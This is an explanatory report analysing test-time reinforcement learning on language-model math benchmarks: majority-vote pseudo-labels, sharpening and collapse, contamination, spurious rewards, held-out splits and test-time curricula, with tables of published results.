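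Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with rewards based on the true answers. Its score over the course of training was only slightly better than with majority votes, so having the answers would have helped a developer very little on that benchmark. They made this comparison only on MATH-500, where the model's majority answers are usually right, and the gap could be much wider on a harder test.

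### Mostly right rewards from mostly wrong labels

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial majority answers were correct for only 37% of the AIME 2024 questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. This is because a wrong response correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the majority answer, even if the majority answer is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit".

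Suppose the correct answer to a question is 204. Of 32 responses, five give 118, three give 204, and the other 24 give various other numbers, none of them more than four times, so the pseudo-label is 118. The program wrongly rewards the five responses that give 118 and wrongly withholds the reward from the three that give 204, but it correctly withholds it from the other 24, so 75% of the rewards are right. If the model had instead answered 118 twenty times, 204 ten times and something else twice, only two of the 32 rewards would be right.

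Qwen2.5-Math-7B was closer to the scattered case, since its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its responses on average. Overall, 92% of the rewards were right. Every reward is right when the pseudo-label is right, so about 87% of the rewards were right on the questions with wrong pseudo-labels.

The 92% is less impressive than it looks. The model started with a score of 12.9%, so a program that gave every response a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from it. In the example with scattered answers, the program rewards only five responses, all of them wrong. The correctness of the rewarded answer matters most, and at the start that answer was correct for 37% of the questions.

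Lucky hits should also be rarer on multiple-choice tests, because wrong responses can spread over at most three options. That may partly explain why scores on GPQA-Diamond changed so little.

### How repeated votes sharpen the answers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what repeated updates do to the answers to a single question. Let *p* be the share of the model's responses that give the majority answer, and let *q* be that share after an update. The reward is 1 for those responses and 0 for the rest, so the expected reward after the update is *q*. Training also commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the current model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, multiplied by a constant β. The best update therefore maximizes

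*q* − β [*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives

log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + 1/β

Each update thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *e*^(1/β). Solving for *q* gives

*q* = *p* *e*^(1/β) / (*p* *e*^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

If the majority share is 0.40 and β = 1, the numerator is 0.40 × 2.718 = 1.087 and the denominator is 1.087 + 0.60 = 1.687, so the share rises to 0.64. A second update raises it to 0.83, and a third to 0.93. The formula does not include the correct answer, so the share grows in the same way whether the majority is right or wrong.

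He and colleagues proved that the share approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update increases its share. In the end the model gives its first majority answer every time. They call this *sharpening*. Real training moves only part of the way to *q* at each update, so it takes more steps than the formula implies.

Two invented questions show what sharpening does to a score. On question A, the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, and no wrong answer is as common. On question B, it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 30% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 30%. The table shows the percentage of correct responses to each question with β = 1, and the two scores. maj@*n* is calculated with enough samples for the most common answer to win every vote.

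| Updates | Question A | Question B | pass@1 | maj@*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 50 |
| 1 | 64.4 | 17.8 | 41.1 | 50 |
| 2 | 83.1 | 8.4 | 45.8 | 50 |
| 3 | 93.1 | 3.5 | 48.3 | 50 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Pass@1 rises by 15 points towards maj@*n*, which doesn't change. The developer could have got 50% from the original model by sampling many responses to each question and taking a vote. Training teaches the model to give the majority answer in a single response. If both questions had been like question B, pass@1 would have fallen from 30% to 0. By this theory, the method raises pass@1 if the model's majority answers are right more often than its single answers.

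The AIME 2024 result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fits this account well. The first majority votes were right on 37% of the questions, and pass@1 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The final score is about one question above the predicted 37%, since each question is worth 3.3 points.

Other results exceed what sharpening alone could produce. On AMC, the final pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was more than 20 points above its initial maj@16, so some majority answers that were initially wrong must have become right during training. The theory cannot explain this because it treats each question separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training on one can change its answer to another.

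He et al. also trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 questions picked at random from MATH-500, for 100 passes. These runs rewarded low entropy instead of agreement with a majority, but the same theory covers both. In 22 of the 25 runs, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

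### Collapse and the number of questions

Sharpening should stop once the model always gives the same answer to each question. In long runs on large sets, however, accuracy eventually falls. In one study, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Early in training, majority votes raised its scores at least as much as true answers did. Later, the model agreed with its own majority increasingly often while its accuracy fell. They varied the temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of responses, but the best settings only postponed the collapse to around 1,000 steps.

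They then varied the number of training questions from 32 to 16,384 while keeping the number of training steps at 600. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer questions and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 questions using three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 questions and always collapsed with 512. Repetition can't have caused the collapse, because the model saw each of the 32 questions 600 times and most of the 16,384 questions only once.

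He and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a small set of questions by making small, local changes. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 questions had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a fuller explanation. Some changes to a model mainly affect its answer to one question, while others shift its answers to all questions in the same direction, for instance towards small numbers. When a model trains on *N* questions, a change specific to one question gets 1/*N* of the training signal, but a shared change gets signal from every question. A small accidental shift in a shared direction keeps growing while the model has not settled on an answer to many of the questions. With few questions, the model settles on its answers before the shift becomes large, but with many questions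 it settles more slowly, and the shift may grow until the model gives the same answer to everything.

In Ding's simplified model, where every question has two possible answers, collapse begins at about

*N*_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²*G*)

questions. Here δ is the size of the accidental push, λ measures how strongly the questions share parameters, and *G* is larger when the model starts out less confident. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In one set of simulations it was about 536, though its closeness to 512 is a coincidence, because it depends on the λ that Ding chose. In the runs that collapsed, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of guessing, while the model's reward for agreeing with itself rose to 99.9%.

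Ding also trained a small transformer to judge which of two groups of digits has the larger sum. A version that could not push all its answers in the same direction never collapsed. When Ding restored that ability, collapse returned. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in small networks, but Ding did not test any pretrained language model. There is also no way yet to predict the safe number of questions for a particular model. Forecasts based on the network's state after brief training with labels, but before any training on majority votes, were right in 71% of cases, no more often than always forecasting collapse.

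Many benchmarks are small enough to fall in the stable range. AIME has 30 questions a year and the AMC set has 83. GPQA-Diamond, with 198, lies between the largest set that stayed stable and the smallest that collapsed. MATH-500 is almost as large as the smallest set that collapsed, yet ten passes through it gave some of the largest gains in the table. The size at which training collapses evidently depends on the model and the length of training. A developer who trains on the exposed questions of a hard mathematics test is therefore less likely to see training collapse than one who uses the method as a general substitute for labeled data.

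Training can reinforce wrong answers even when it remains stable. He and colleagues picked 32 questions on which almost all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong. Training did not collapse, and scores on other tests rose, but after 100 steps the majority answer was wrong on all 32. If those questions had been the benchmark, the model would have ended up with a score near zero.

### When the majority is wrong

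*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a majority vote can give the wrong label. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or it may be right but lose the vote by chance in a small sample. Taking more samples helps only with the second problem.

When the model's most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the label more likely to be wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time. With three samples, the correct answer wins the vote 35% of the time. With 15 samples it wins 21% of the time, and with 63 only about 5%.

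Wang and colleagues ran test-time reinforcement learning on five models that had already been trained to follow instructions. They report accuracy after a fixed amount of training, because a developer without the answers can't tell when the score has peaked. The table gives some of their results, in percent.

| Model | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
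| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8 → collapse | 50.7 → 62.3 | 24.1 → 23.5 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4 → 3.3 | 63.5 → 70.9 | 29.6 → 28.8 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1 → 17.4 | 74.0 → 79.5 | 34.3 → 36.9 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0 → 15.2 | 73.2 → 77.9 | 25.8 → 28.4 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3 → collapse | 40.3 → 57.4 | 26.4 → 27.9 | 43.5 → collapse |

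All five models improved on MATH-500, by 5 to 17 points. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, which has 1,351 multiple-choice questions, two models improved and three got worse, some of them badly. The set's large size may have contributed to the declines, but a small set doesn't prevent collapse. Two models collapsed on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions. Those models could solve almost none of the questions, so almost every pseudo-label was wrong. Over 240 passes, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct came to give nearly the same answer to a question every time, and its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero.

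Averages can hide losses on individual questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each question through training, using three models and two benchmarks. In 44.5% of cases, the model kept solving a question it could already solve, with fewer wrong attempts. In 21.6%, it lost accuracy on a question it had been able to solve. It learned to solve a question it couldn't solve before in only 0.7% of cases.

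The losses depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of the questions and learned 0.2%, while the stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on 0.8% and learned 0.4%. Llama's score still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so its gains on the remaining questions must have outweighed the losses.

Lin and colleagues also found that the majority answer can change from correct to wrong during training. On the questions that Llama got worse at or never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the last third. This contradicts the sharpening theorem's assumption that the same answer keeps winning. Some of these questions started like question A in the example and ended like question B. Once a wrong answer became the majority, the correct one rarely regained it.

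A developer can detect part of this without the answers by tracking the *flip rate*, the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It rises early and then falls as the model settles. Lin and colleagues used it to decide when to weaken the rewards, when to give some reward to common minority answers, and when to skip a question. Across four mathematics benchmarks, this raised Llama's average score from 24.1% with the ordinary method to 29.2%, and Qwen3-4B's from 57.6% to 59.7%.

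Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, likewise tried to reward correct minority answers. If seven responses give a wrong answer and four give the right one, the ordinary method gives the four no reward. Their version rewards every reasonably common answer according to how often the model gives it and how confident the model is in it, with a bonus for confident minority answers. On AIME 2024, it raised the final score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% to 19.8%, a difference of about one question. Its average gain over the ordinary method on five benchmarks was 2 to 3 points.

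These corrections work best while the model's answers to a question still vary. If it gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, the flip rate is low, the vote is decisive, and there are few minority answers to reward. As Wang and colleagues point out, such a majority looks as reliable as a correct one, and telling the two apart generally requires outside information, such as the withheld answer.

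## How much of the majority-vote gain comes from seeing the test

The gains of 5 to 40 points from majority-vote training on mathematics benchmarks include any improvement that did not depend on seeing the test questions. A developer without those questions might have achieved much of the same gain by fixing a bad prompt, training on other mathematics questions, or sampling many answers and choosing the most common one.

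### Low starting scores

In a 2025 critique, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the score in the developer's release or in a standardized evaluation. Most of the papers reported a starting score that was much too low, so it was unclear how much the training had helped. Quite a few of the trained models scored below the correct starting score. The suspected causes include an unsuitable sampling temperature, a tight limit on response length, and a program that failed to find the answer in the response.

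The seven papers did not include the method of Zuo and colleagues, but two of them trained models on majority votes. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that such training quickly rivals training on true answers. According to a summary of the critique, Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, the starting scores were much lower than in practice, which suggests differences in temperature or prompt. This makes the size of the gain uncertain but doesn't show that there was no gain.

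The other paper, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested majority votes as a training reward alongside several stranger rewards. Training on majority votes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 27.1 points, from about 49%. A standardized evaluation gives the model 64.3% before this training, which would reduce the gain to about 12 points. Measured from 64.3%, the gain Zuo and colleagues reported for this model would shrink from 36.7 points to 19.1.

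These corrections may be too large, because they subtract scores from different evaluations. A better prompt might also raise the trained model's score. It would probably help the trained model less, since training has already taught it to answer in the required form, but confirming this would require scoring both models in both evaluations. Chandak and colleagues did not rerun the trained models, and they asked researchers to release trained models and their individual answers in future.

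Some of Zuo and colleagues' results also suggest that the starting scores were too low. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest questions in MATH-500 right, compared with 36.3% at medium difficulty. A lack of mathematical skill would produce the opposite pattern. Its responses to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens before training, with a limit of 3,072, and 624 tokens after. The untrained model probably kept generating text until the limit cut it off, often without giving a final answer that the program could read.

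Training raised this model's score on the whole benchmark by 40.3 points, to 73.0%. The version that Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions started at 73.2% in the tests by Wang and colleagues and gained only 4.7 points from majority votes. In another paper on the list from Baobao Algorithm Notes, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single question with its answer raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. A developer with hardly any questions therefore seems able to get most of the 40 points.

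Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, attribute many such gains to familiarity with the task. They propose giving every model the same practice on the test before comparing models, first on one labeled example and then on majority votes. This practice raised a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500, so the model almost certainly knew much of the mathematics beforehand. A version that other researchers had trained for reasoning fell from 50.0% to 46.3% after the same practice, which cut its lead from 49.4 points to 5.8.

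### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* also reports gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 points from rewarding responses just for using the right format. Majority-vote rewards added 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than random rewards.

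Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to a safeguard in the training algorithm, which stops rewarding changes once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value. Without this safeguard, random rewards should teach a model nothing, because they push every response up as often as down. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.90 would have to rise to 1.08 to reach the upper limit, which is impossible, so the limit never stops an upward push. It does stop downward pushes at 0.72. On balance, tokens that were already likely become more likely, and the model does more of what it usually did.

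One of those habits is useful in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often writes its solution as a computer program, although it can't run the program. Random and other uninformative rewards increased the share of such responses from 65% to more than 90%. A different prompt can also help. A follow-up paper, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt improved the untrained model's performance by 19.4%.

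Replacing majority votes with random rewards removes only the information in the votes and keeps the questions and the training procedure the same. The comparison shows that the votes contributed little for this model, but it can't show whether the questions mattered, because the model trained on them in both cases.

The result also depends on the model. Rewards of this kind often fail to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found that random rewards had little effect or did harm. Zuo and colleagues used majority votes to raise the same model's MATH-500 score by 15.1 points, so the votes evidently gave Llama useful information.

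### Questions the model already knew

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen models had seen the benchmarks, with answers, in their original training data. They gave each model the first 60% of each question and checked whether it could complete the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of questions each model completed exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
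|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only this first part, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%.

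If a model has partly memorized a benchmark's answers from earlier training, training on the questions alone may make it produce those answers more reliably. Its score would then rise because the answers had leaked years before, even though the developer withheld them in this step. Such a gain would be a poor guide to how much questions alone can raise scores on a benchmark whose answers have stayed private.

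To separate memorization from skill, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers, so no model can have trained on them. A typical problem combines squares, fractions and brackets, with an answer such as 8586.00036544592. On these problems, rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the success of random rewards on MATH-500.

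The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive, but long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. A habit of writing code without running it might help organize an algebra solution, but it won't produce a dozen correct decimal places, so Shao and colleagues' explanation also fits this result. Wu and colleagues also didn't use ordinary majority votes as a reward, so their clean problems don't test majority-vote training itself.

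Leaked answers cannot account for all of the gain from majority votes, because models also improved on less contaminated benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B completed none of the AIME 2025 questions in the table, yet its instruction-following version improved from 6.1% to 17.4% on that test in experiments by Wang and colleagues. Llama gained 15.1 points on MATH-500, although it could complete hardly any of the questions.

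### Gains on questions outside the training set

If majority-vote training mainly teaches general habits, it should also help on questions the model did not train on. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time, and its scores on the others also rose substantially. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, and its AIME 2024 score rose as well. In their run on about 17,000 mathematics questions, the early gains were also on tests outside the training set.

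These adaptation gains show that some of the total gain doesn't depend on seeing the test questions. They don't show how much, because one competition's questions are an imperfect substitute for another's. If training on AMC helps less on AIME than training on AIME itself, the difference may come from seeing the exact questions or just from seeing questions of the right kind. The transfer gains are also measured from the same untrained models, so a low starting score inflates them in the same way.

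Training on wrong labels can still improve answers to other questions. Training on the 32 questions whose majority answers were nearly all wrong raised scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. He and colleagues also ran a smaller version that rewarded confident responses. They took six MATH-500 questions on which the most confident response was usually wrong and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The copies learned to correctly answer two other questions that the original model got wrong. He and colleagues had chosen those two questions from earlier runs in which the model's most confident response was usually correct, so the experiment shows that transfer can happen but not how common it is.

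Wilson (2026) offers an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update averages the changes from many questions. If the wrong majority answers have nothing in common, the changes they cause point in different directions and largely cancel out, while the changes that improve general reasoning add up. Consistent with this, measurements on five models found that an update from majority votes resembled an update from true answers as closely as two updates from true answers resembled each other.

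The errors must be unrelated to each other. When Wilson flipped up to 30% of the true labels at random, the direction of the update hardly changed, but flipping the same share by a shared rule destroyed it. The equivalence also holds only for one update at a time. Over a whole run, training on true answers still gave higher majority-vote scores on questions held out from training.

Wilson's account fits the transfer results well. If the useful part of each update is the part that many questions share, then training on another set of questions should supply most of it. The part specific to each question pushes the model towards the majority answer to that question, which raises the score only where the majority is right. On the 32 hard questions, this push made the answers worse. A developer whose exposed questions are very difficult might therefore get a higher score by training on easier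 ones, in which case the test-specific gain would be negative.

Self-training also carries over to harder puzzles. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* describes training Gemma 3 4B on its own answers to small logic puzzles and then testing it on puzzles of all sizes. After three rounds, pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%. The share of puzzles the model solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%, so it had become more reliable at puzzles it could already solve occasionally.

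### Training on a third of the test

A more informative comparison is to train on some of a benchmark's questions and leave out the rest. *SelectTTRL* (Li, Yue and Gao, 2026) did this to save computing time. It has the model answer each question once and measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the state that goes with correct answers on a separate quiz. It then trains the model only on questions between the 25th and 60th percentiles of this measure, in order to skip those the model already answers reliably and those on which its majority answer is likely to be wrong.

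Li and colleagues compared training on this selection with training on a random 35% of the questions and on the whole test, and scored each resulting model on all the questions. Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's pass@1 was 57.8% after training on the whole test, 56.3% with the selected questions and 55.1% with the random ones. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the averages were 44.4%, 42.9% and 41.4%.

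These averages don't give the gains, because the comparison has no row for the untrained model. Zuo and colleagues did measure untrained scores for Qwen3-8B on four of the benchmarks, which allows a rough estimate. Suppose that the questions in the random 35% gained as much as they did when the model trained on the whole test, and that the other 65% gained a fraction *u* of that amount. The fraction of the full gain that remains is then

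*r* = 0.35 + 0.65*u*

*r* would be 0.35 if nothing carried over to the untrained questions and 1 if everything did. The table gives pass@1 in percent, with *u* in the last column.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Random 35% | All questions | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 87.2 | 0.85 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 48.1 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 0.82 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 40.4 | 0.50 |
| AMC | 57.8 | 63.9 | 67.9 | 0.39 |

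On MATH-500, about 85% of the gain seems to have carried over to questions that the model did not train on. The figures for AIME and AMC are lower and less certain. Zuo and colleagues used a lower limit on response length, so the true starting scores in the other study may have been higher. In another experiment, Li and colleagues give the untrained model 30.0% on AIME 2024, which would reduce *u* from 0.50 to 0.35. But *u* is just as likely to be too low. A random third of AIME is only about ten questions, and part of the loss may come from this smaller sample, since a model can learn less from ten questions than from 30 whether or not they are in the test. With 30 questions in the test, chance also affects the scores.

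The random third is the better guide because the questions that SelectTTRL's own selection leaves out differ from those it includes. A high score under that selection could mean either that the gains carried over or that the program left out questions on which training does little.

### Training on half of MATH-500

Wang and Heckel made the most direct measurement. To test whether training on the test questions makes their method overfit, they randomly split MATH-500 into two halves of 250 questions. They trained each model on one half, using a single labeled example and then majority votes, and compared its scores on the two halves. Because the split was random, the other half is a matched control, and the difference in scores estimates the test-specific gain.

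The scores on the two halves were nearly equal. Plotted against each other, they lie close to the line of equal scores, and the best-fit line runs only slightly below it. Almost all of the gain on MATH-500 in these models was therefore adaptation gain, including any gain from learning the format. The models were small, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and most came from the Qwen family.

A small test-specific gain could still exist. At a score of about 70%, two random halves of MATH-500 can easily differ by 4 points because one contains harder questions. If every model used the same split, averaging over the models would not remove that difference. Training a second copy of each model on the other half would remove it, because each half would then serve once as the training set and once as the control.

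Contamination is less of a problem for this comparison than for the others. A Qwen model that has memorised MATH-500 should have memorised both halves about equally well, so contamination raises both scores without changing the difference between them. Contamination may still make the result less typical, since a model that recalls many answers has less to gain from training on particular questions.

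MATH-500 is also easy by current standards. The estimates from SelectTTRL are consistent with a larger test-specific gain on AIME and AMC, which have few questions to learn from. On a much harder test, the gain could be negative. We can't check either possibility with the split on MATH-500.

### Voting without training

A developer can also get much of the gain without training, by taking a majority vote on each question. This doesn't require seeing the questions beforehand, and users get the same benefit on their own questions if the product also takes votes.

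On AIME 2024, voting alone would have given Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 24 of the 27 points it gained from training. Training has a larger advantage over voting on some other tests. Zuo and colleagues found that single answers from the trained model beat a vote over 64 answers from the untrained one on every benchmark they compared. But part of this advantage may also come from the format. An untrained model produces fewer useful votes if it doesn't finish its responses or puts its answers where the program can't find them, so a better prompt would raise the voting score as well as the starting score.

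Voting still raises scores after training. In tests by Li and colleagues, after Qwen3-8B had trained on all of AIME 2024, its single answers were right 40.4% of the time and a vote over 16 answers was right on 50.0% of the questions. On MATH-500, the figures were 87.2% and 92.4%. A developer who wants the highest possible score would both train the model and use voting. An evaluator who compares a trained model's votes with an untrained model's single answers would overstate the gain from training.

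Voting also takes far fewer responses for a single test. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of the 30 AIME questions in each of 80 passes, or 153,600 in all. Voting once on each question with 64 responses takes 1,920. Training takes fewer responses than voting only if the trained model then answers more than about 2,400 questions with one response each, nearly all from outside the test.

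## Choosing training data that resembles the questions

Majority votes can reward wrong answers. A developer can avoid this by training on other problems that come with correct answers, and using the exposed test questions only to choose which problems to include. The model never trains on the test questions, and nobody has to solve them.

A program chooses the training data by representing each exposed question as a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar questions have vectors pointing in similar directions. It does the same for a large pool of solved problems and picks the ones closest to the exposed questions. For a test question about the last two digits of 3⁵⁰⁰, for instance, it might pick a dozen solved problems about the remainders of large powers.

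### A rule for selecting tasks

In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) call the selected problems a *test-time curriculum*. Their pool has about 265,000 tasks, including school and competition mathematics, programming problems, and general questions on subjects from the natural sciences to history. To get a task's vector, they run the model on the task's text and scale its internal state at the last token to length 1. The similarity *k*(*x*, *x*′) of two tasks is the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors are identical.

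Simply taking the most similar tasks could fill the curriculum with near copies of one problem. Hübotter and colleagues instead use a rule called SIFT, which selects tasks one at a time. Each time, it picks the task that most reduces a measure of uncertainty about how to answer the exposed question *x*\*:

σ²(*x*\*) = *k*(*x*\*, *x*\*) − **k**ᵀ(*K* + λ*I*)⁻¹**k**

Here **k** lists the similarity of *x*\* to each selected task, *K* holds the similarities of the selected tasks to each other, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant set to 0.1.

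Suppose the first selected task has a similarity of 0.8 to the question. The uncertainty falls from 1 to 1 − 0.64/1.1 = 0.42. Adding a copy of that task would reduce it only to 0.39. Adding a task with a similarity of 0.5 to the question and 0 to the first task would reduce it to 0.19, so SIFT selects the less similar task. A larger λ gives more weight to similarity relative to variety.

Hübotter and colleagues selected 1,000 tasks for each benchmark and trained the model on them for two passes, with 16 responses to each task per pass. As in majority-vote training, they made the rewarded responses more likely, but they based the reward on the task's known answer or, for programs, on whether the code passed a set of tests. As a control, they trained the same model in the same way on 1,000 tasks picked at random from the pool.

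### Random tasks against selected tasks

The table shows pass@1 for Qwen3-8B, in percent. The last three columns show how many points higher three models score with selected tasks than with random ones, calculated before rounding. Codeforces, CodeElo and LiveCodeBench are sets of programming problems.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Random tasks | Selected tasks | Lead, Qwen3-8B | Lead, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Lead, Qwen3-8B-Base |
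|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.7 | 41.7 | 50.8 | +9.2 | +4.2 | +7.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 38.3 | 41.7 | +3.3 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| MATH-500 | 69.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 | +2.6 | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| Codeforces | 20.9 | 27.8 | 33.4 | +5.5 | +6.6 | +0.4 |
| CodeElo | 13.7 | 22.7 | 29.3 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.6 | 26.0 | 27.3 | +1.3 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.1 | 56.5 | 58.4 | +1.9 | −0.9 | +3.2 |

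Across the seven benchmarks, Qwen3-8B gained an average of 15.3 points from training on selected tasks and 10.9 from training on random ones, so about 71% of its improvement did not require the test questions. Using the exposed questions to select tasks added the other 4.4 points. It added 2.5 and 2.0 points for the other two models.

These leads include both the adaptation gain and the test-specific gain. Separating them would require a third curriculum, chosen to match other questions of the same kind, such as those from an earlier year of AIME.

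When Hübotter and colleagues drew the random tasks only from the programming part of the pool, the model trained on them achieved only a fraction of the improvement that the selected tasks produced on the programming contests Codeforces and CodeElo. Knowing only the subject of the test would therefore not have been enough to get the full improvement on these contests.

Selection did not always help. Three of the leads in the table are negative, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 61.9% on GPQA-Diamond both before and after training on the selected tasks. Hübotter and colleagues also tested two of the models on five easier benchmarks, and random tasks did better in four of the ten comparisons. On HumanEval+, Qwen3-8B scored 82.8% with random tasks and 80.6% with selected ones. The researchers suggest that the pool may have few useful tasks at that difficulty, or that the benchmarks leave little room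 for improvement. Random choice also did better when the curriculum had only one task, perhaps because the model overfitted to a selected task that was very similar to the test.

The AIME differences are uncertain because each test has only 30 questions, and the model answered each question four times. The 9.2-point lead is 11 more correct answers out of 120, and the 3.3-point lead is four more.

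Solved problems also compare well with majority votes. Majority-vote training on the test questions took Qwen3-8B to 42.5% on AIME 2024 and 30.0% on AIME 2025. Training on randomly chosen solved problems gave 41.7% and 38.3%, so for this model they were at least as useful overall as the test questions without answers. The stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct did better with majority votes than with selected tasks, by 5.8 and 10.0 points. Hübotter and colleagues take this as a sign that their fixed pool of tasks limited what the model could learn. Qwen3-8B got its best scores on all three mathematics benchmarks after training on selected tasks and then on majority votes.

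### Copies of test questions in the pool

A large pool may contain some of the test questions together with their answers. A program that looks for the closest match to each test question would be very likely to find these copies, whereas a random sample of 1,000 tasks would have only a 0.4% chance of including any particular one. Undetected copies would therefore raise the score from training on selected tasks much more than the score from training on random ones.

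To remove copies, Hübotter and colleagues searched for tasks that shared a run of 32 tokens with a benchmark question or whose text was at least 75% similar to one. They removed a mathematics task only if its answer also matched. They did not search WebInstruct-verified, the part of the pool with general questions, so any copies there would have stayed, as would thoroughly reworded copies elsewhere.

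The evidence on whether this mattered is mixed. GPQA-Diamond seems the most exposed, since WebInstruct-verified covers the sciences, but selection changed its scores by only −0.9 to 3.2 points. Selection's average lead across the three models was 6.9 points on AIME 2024 but 0.8 points on AIME 2025. The 2024 questions had been on the web for a year longer, so the pool is more likely to include reworded versions of them. Chance could also explain much of the difference.

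Hübotter and colleagues point to their LiveCodeBench results as evidence that the test questions had not leaked into the model's original training data, because they used only problems released since February 2025. Qwen3-8B gained 6.7 points on this benchmark, but training on randomly chosen tasks was enough to gain 5.3 points.

### Peak scores and answer format

Hübotter and colleagues tested the model every ten steps of training, averaged the scores three tests at a time, and reported the highest average. A developer without the answers could not have known which average was highest.

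Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 40% over 24 tests, and chance typically moves each result by 3.5 points. Averages of three tests then vary by about 2 points, and the highest of eight such averages will typically be about 43%. The model trained on random tasks had the same advantage, so the bias should largely cancel out when it is compared with the model trained on selected tasks. The gain over the untrained model still includes the bias, because the untrained model's score was not picked from a series.

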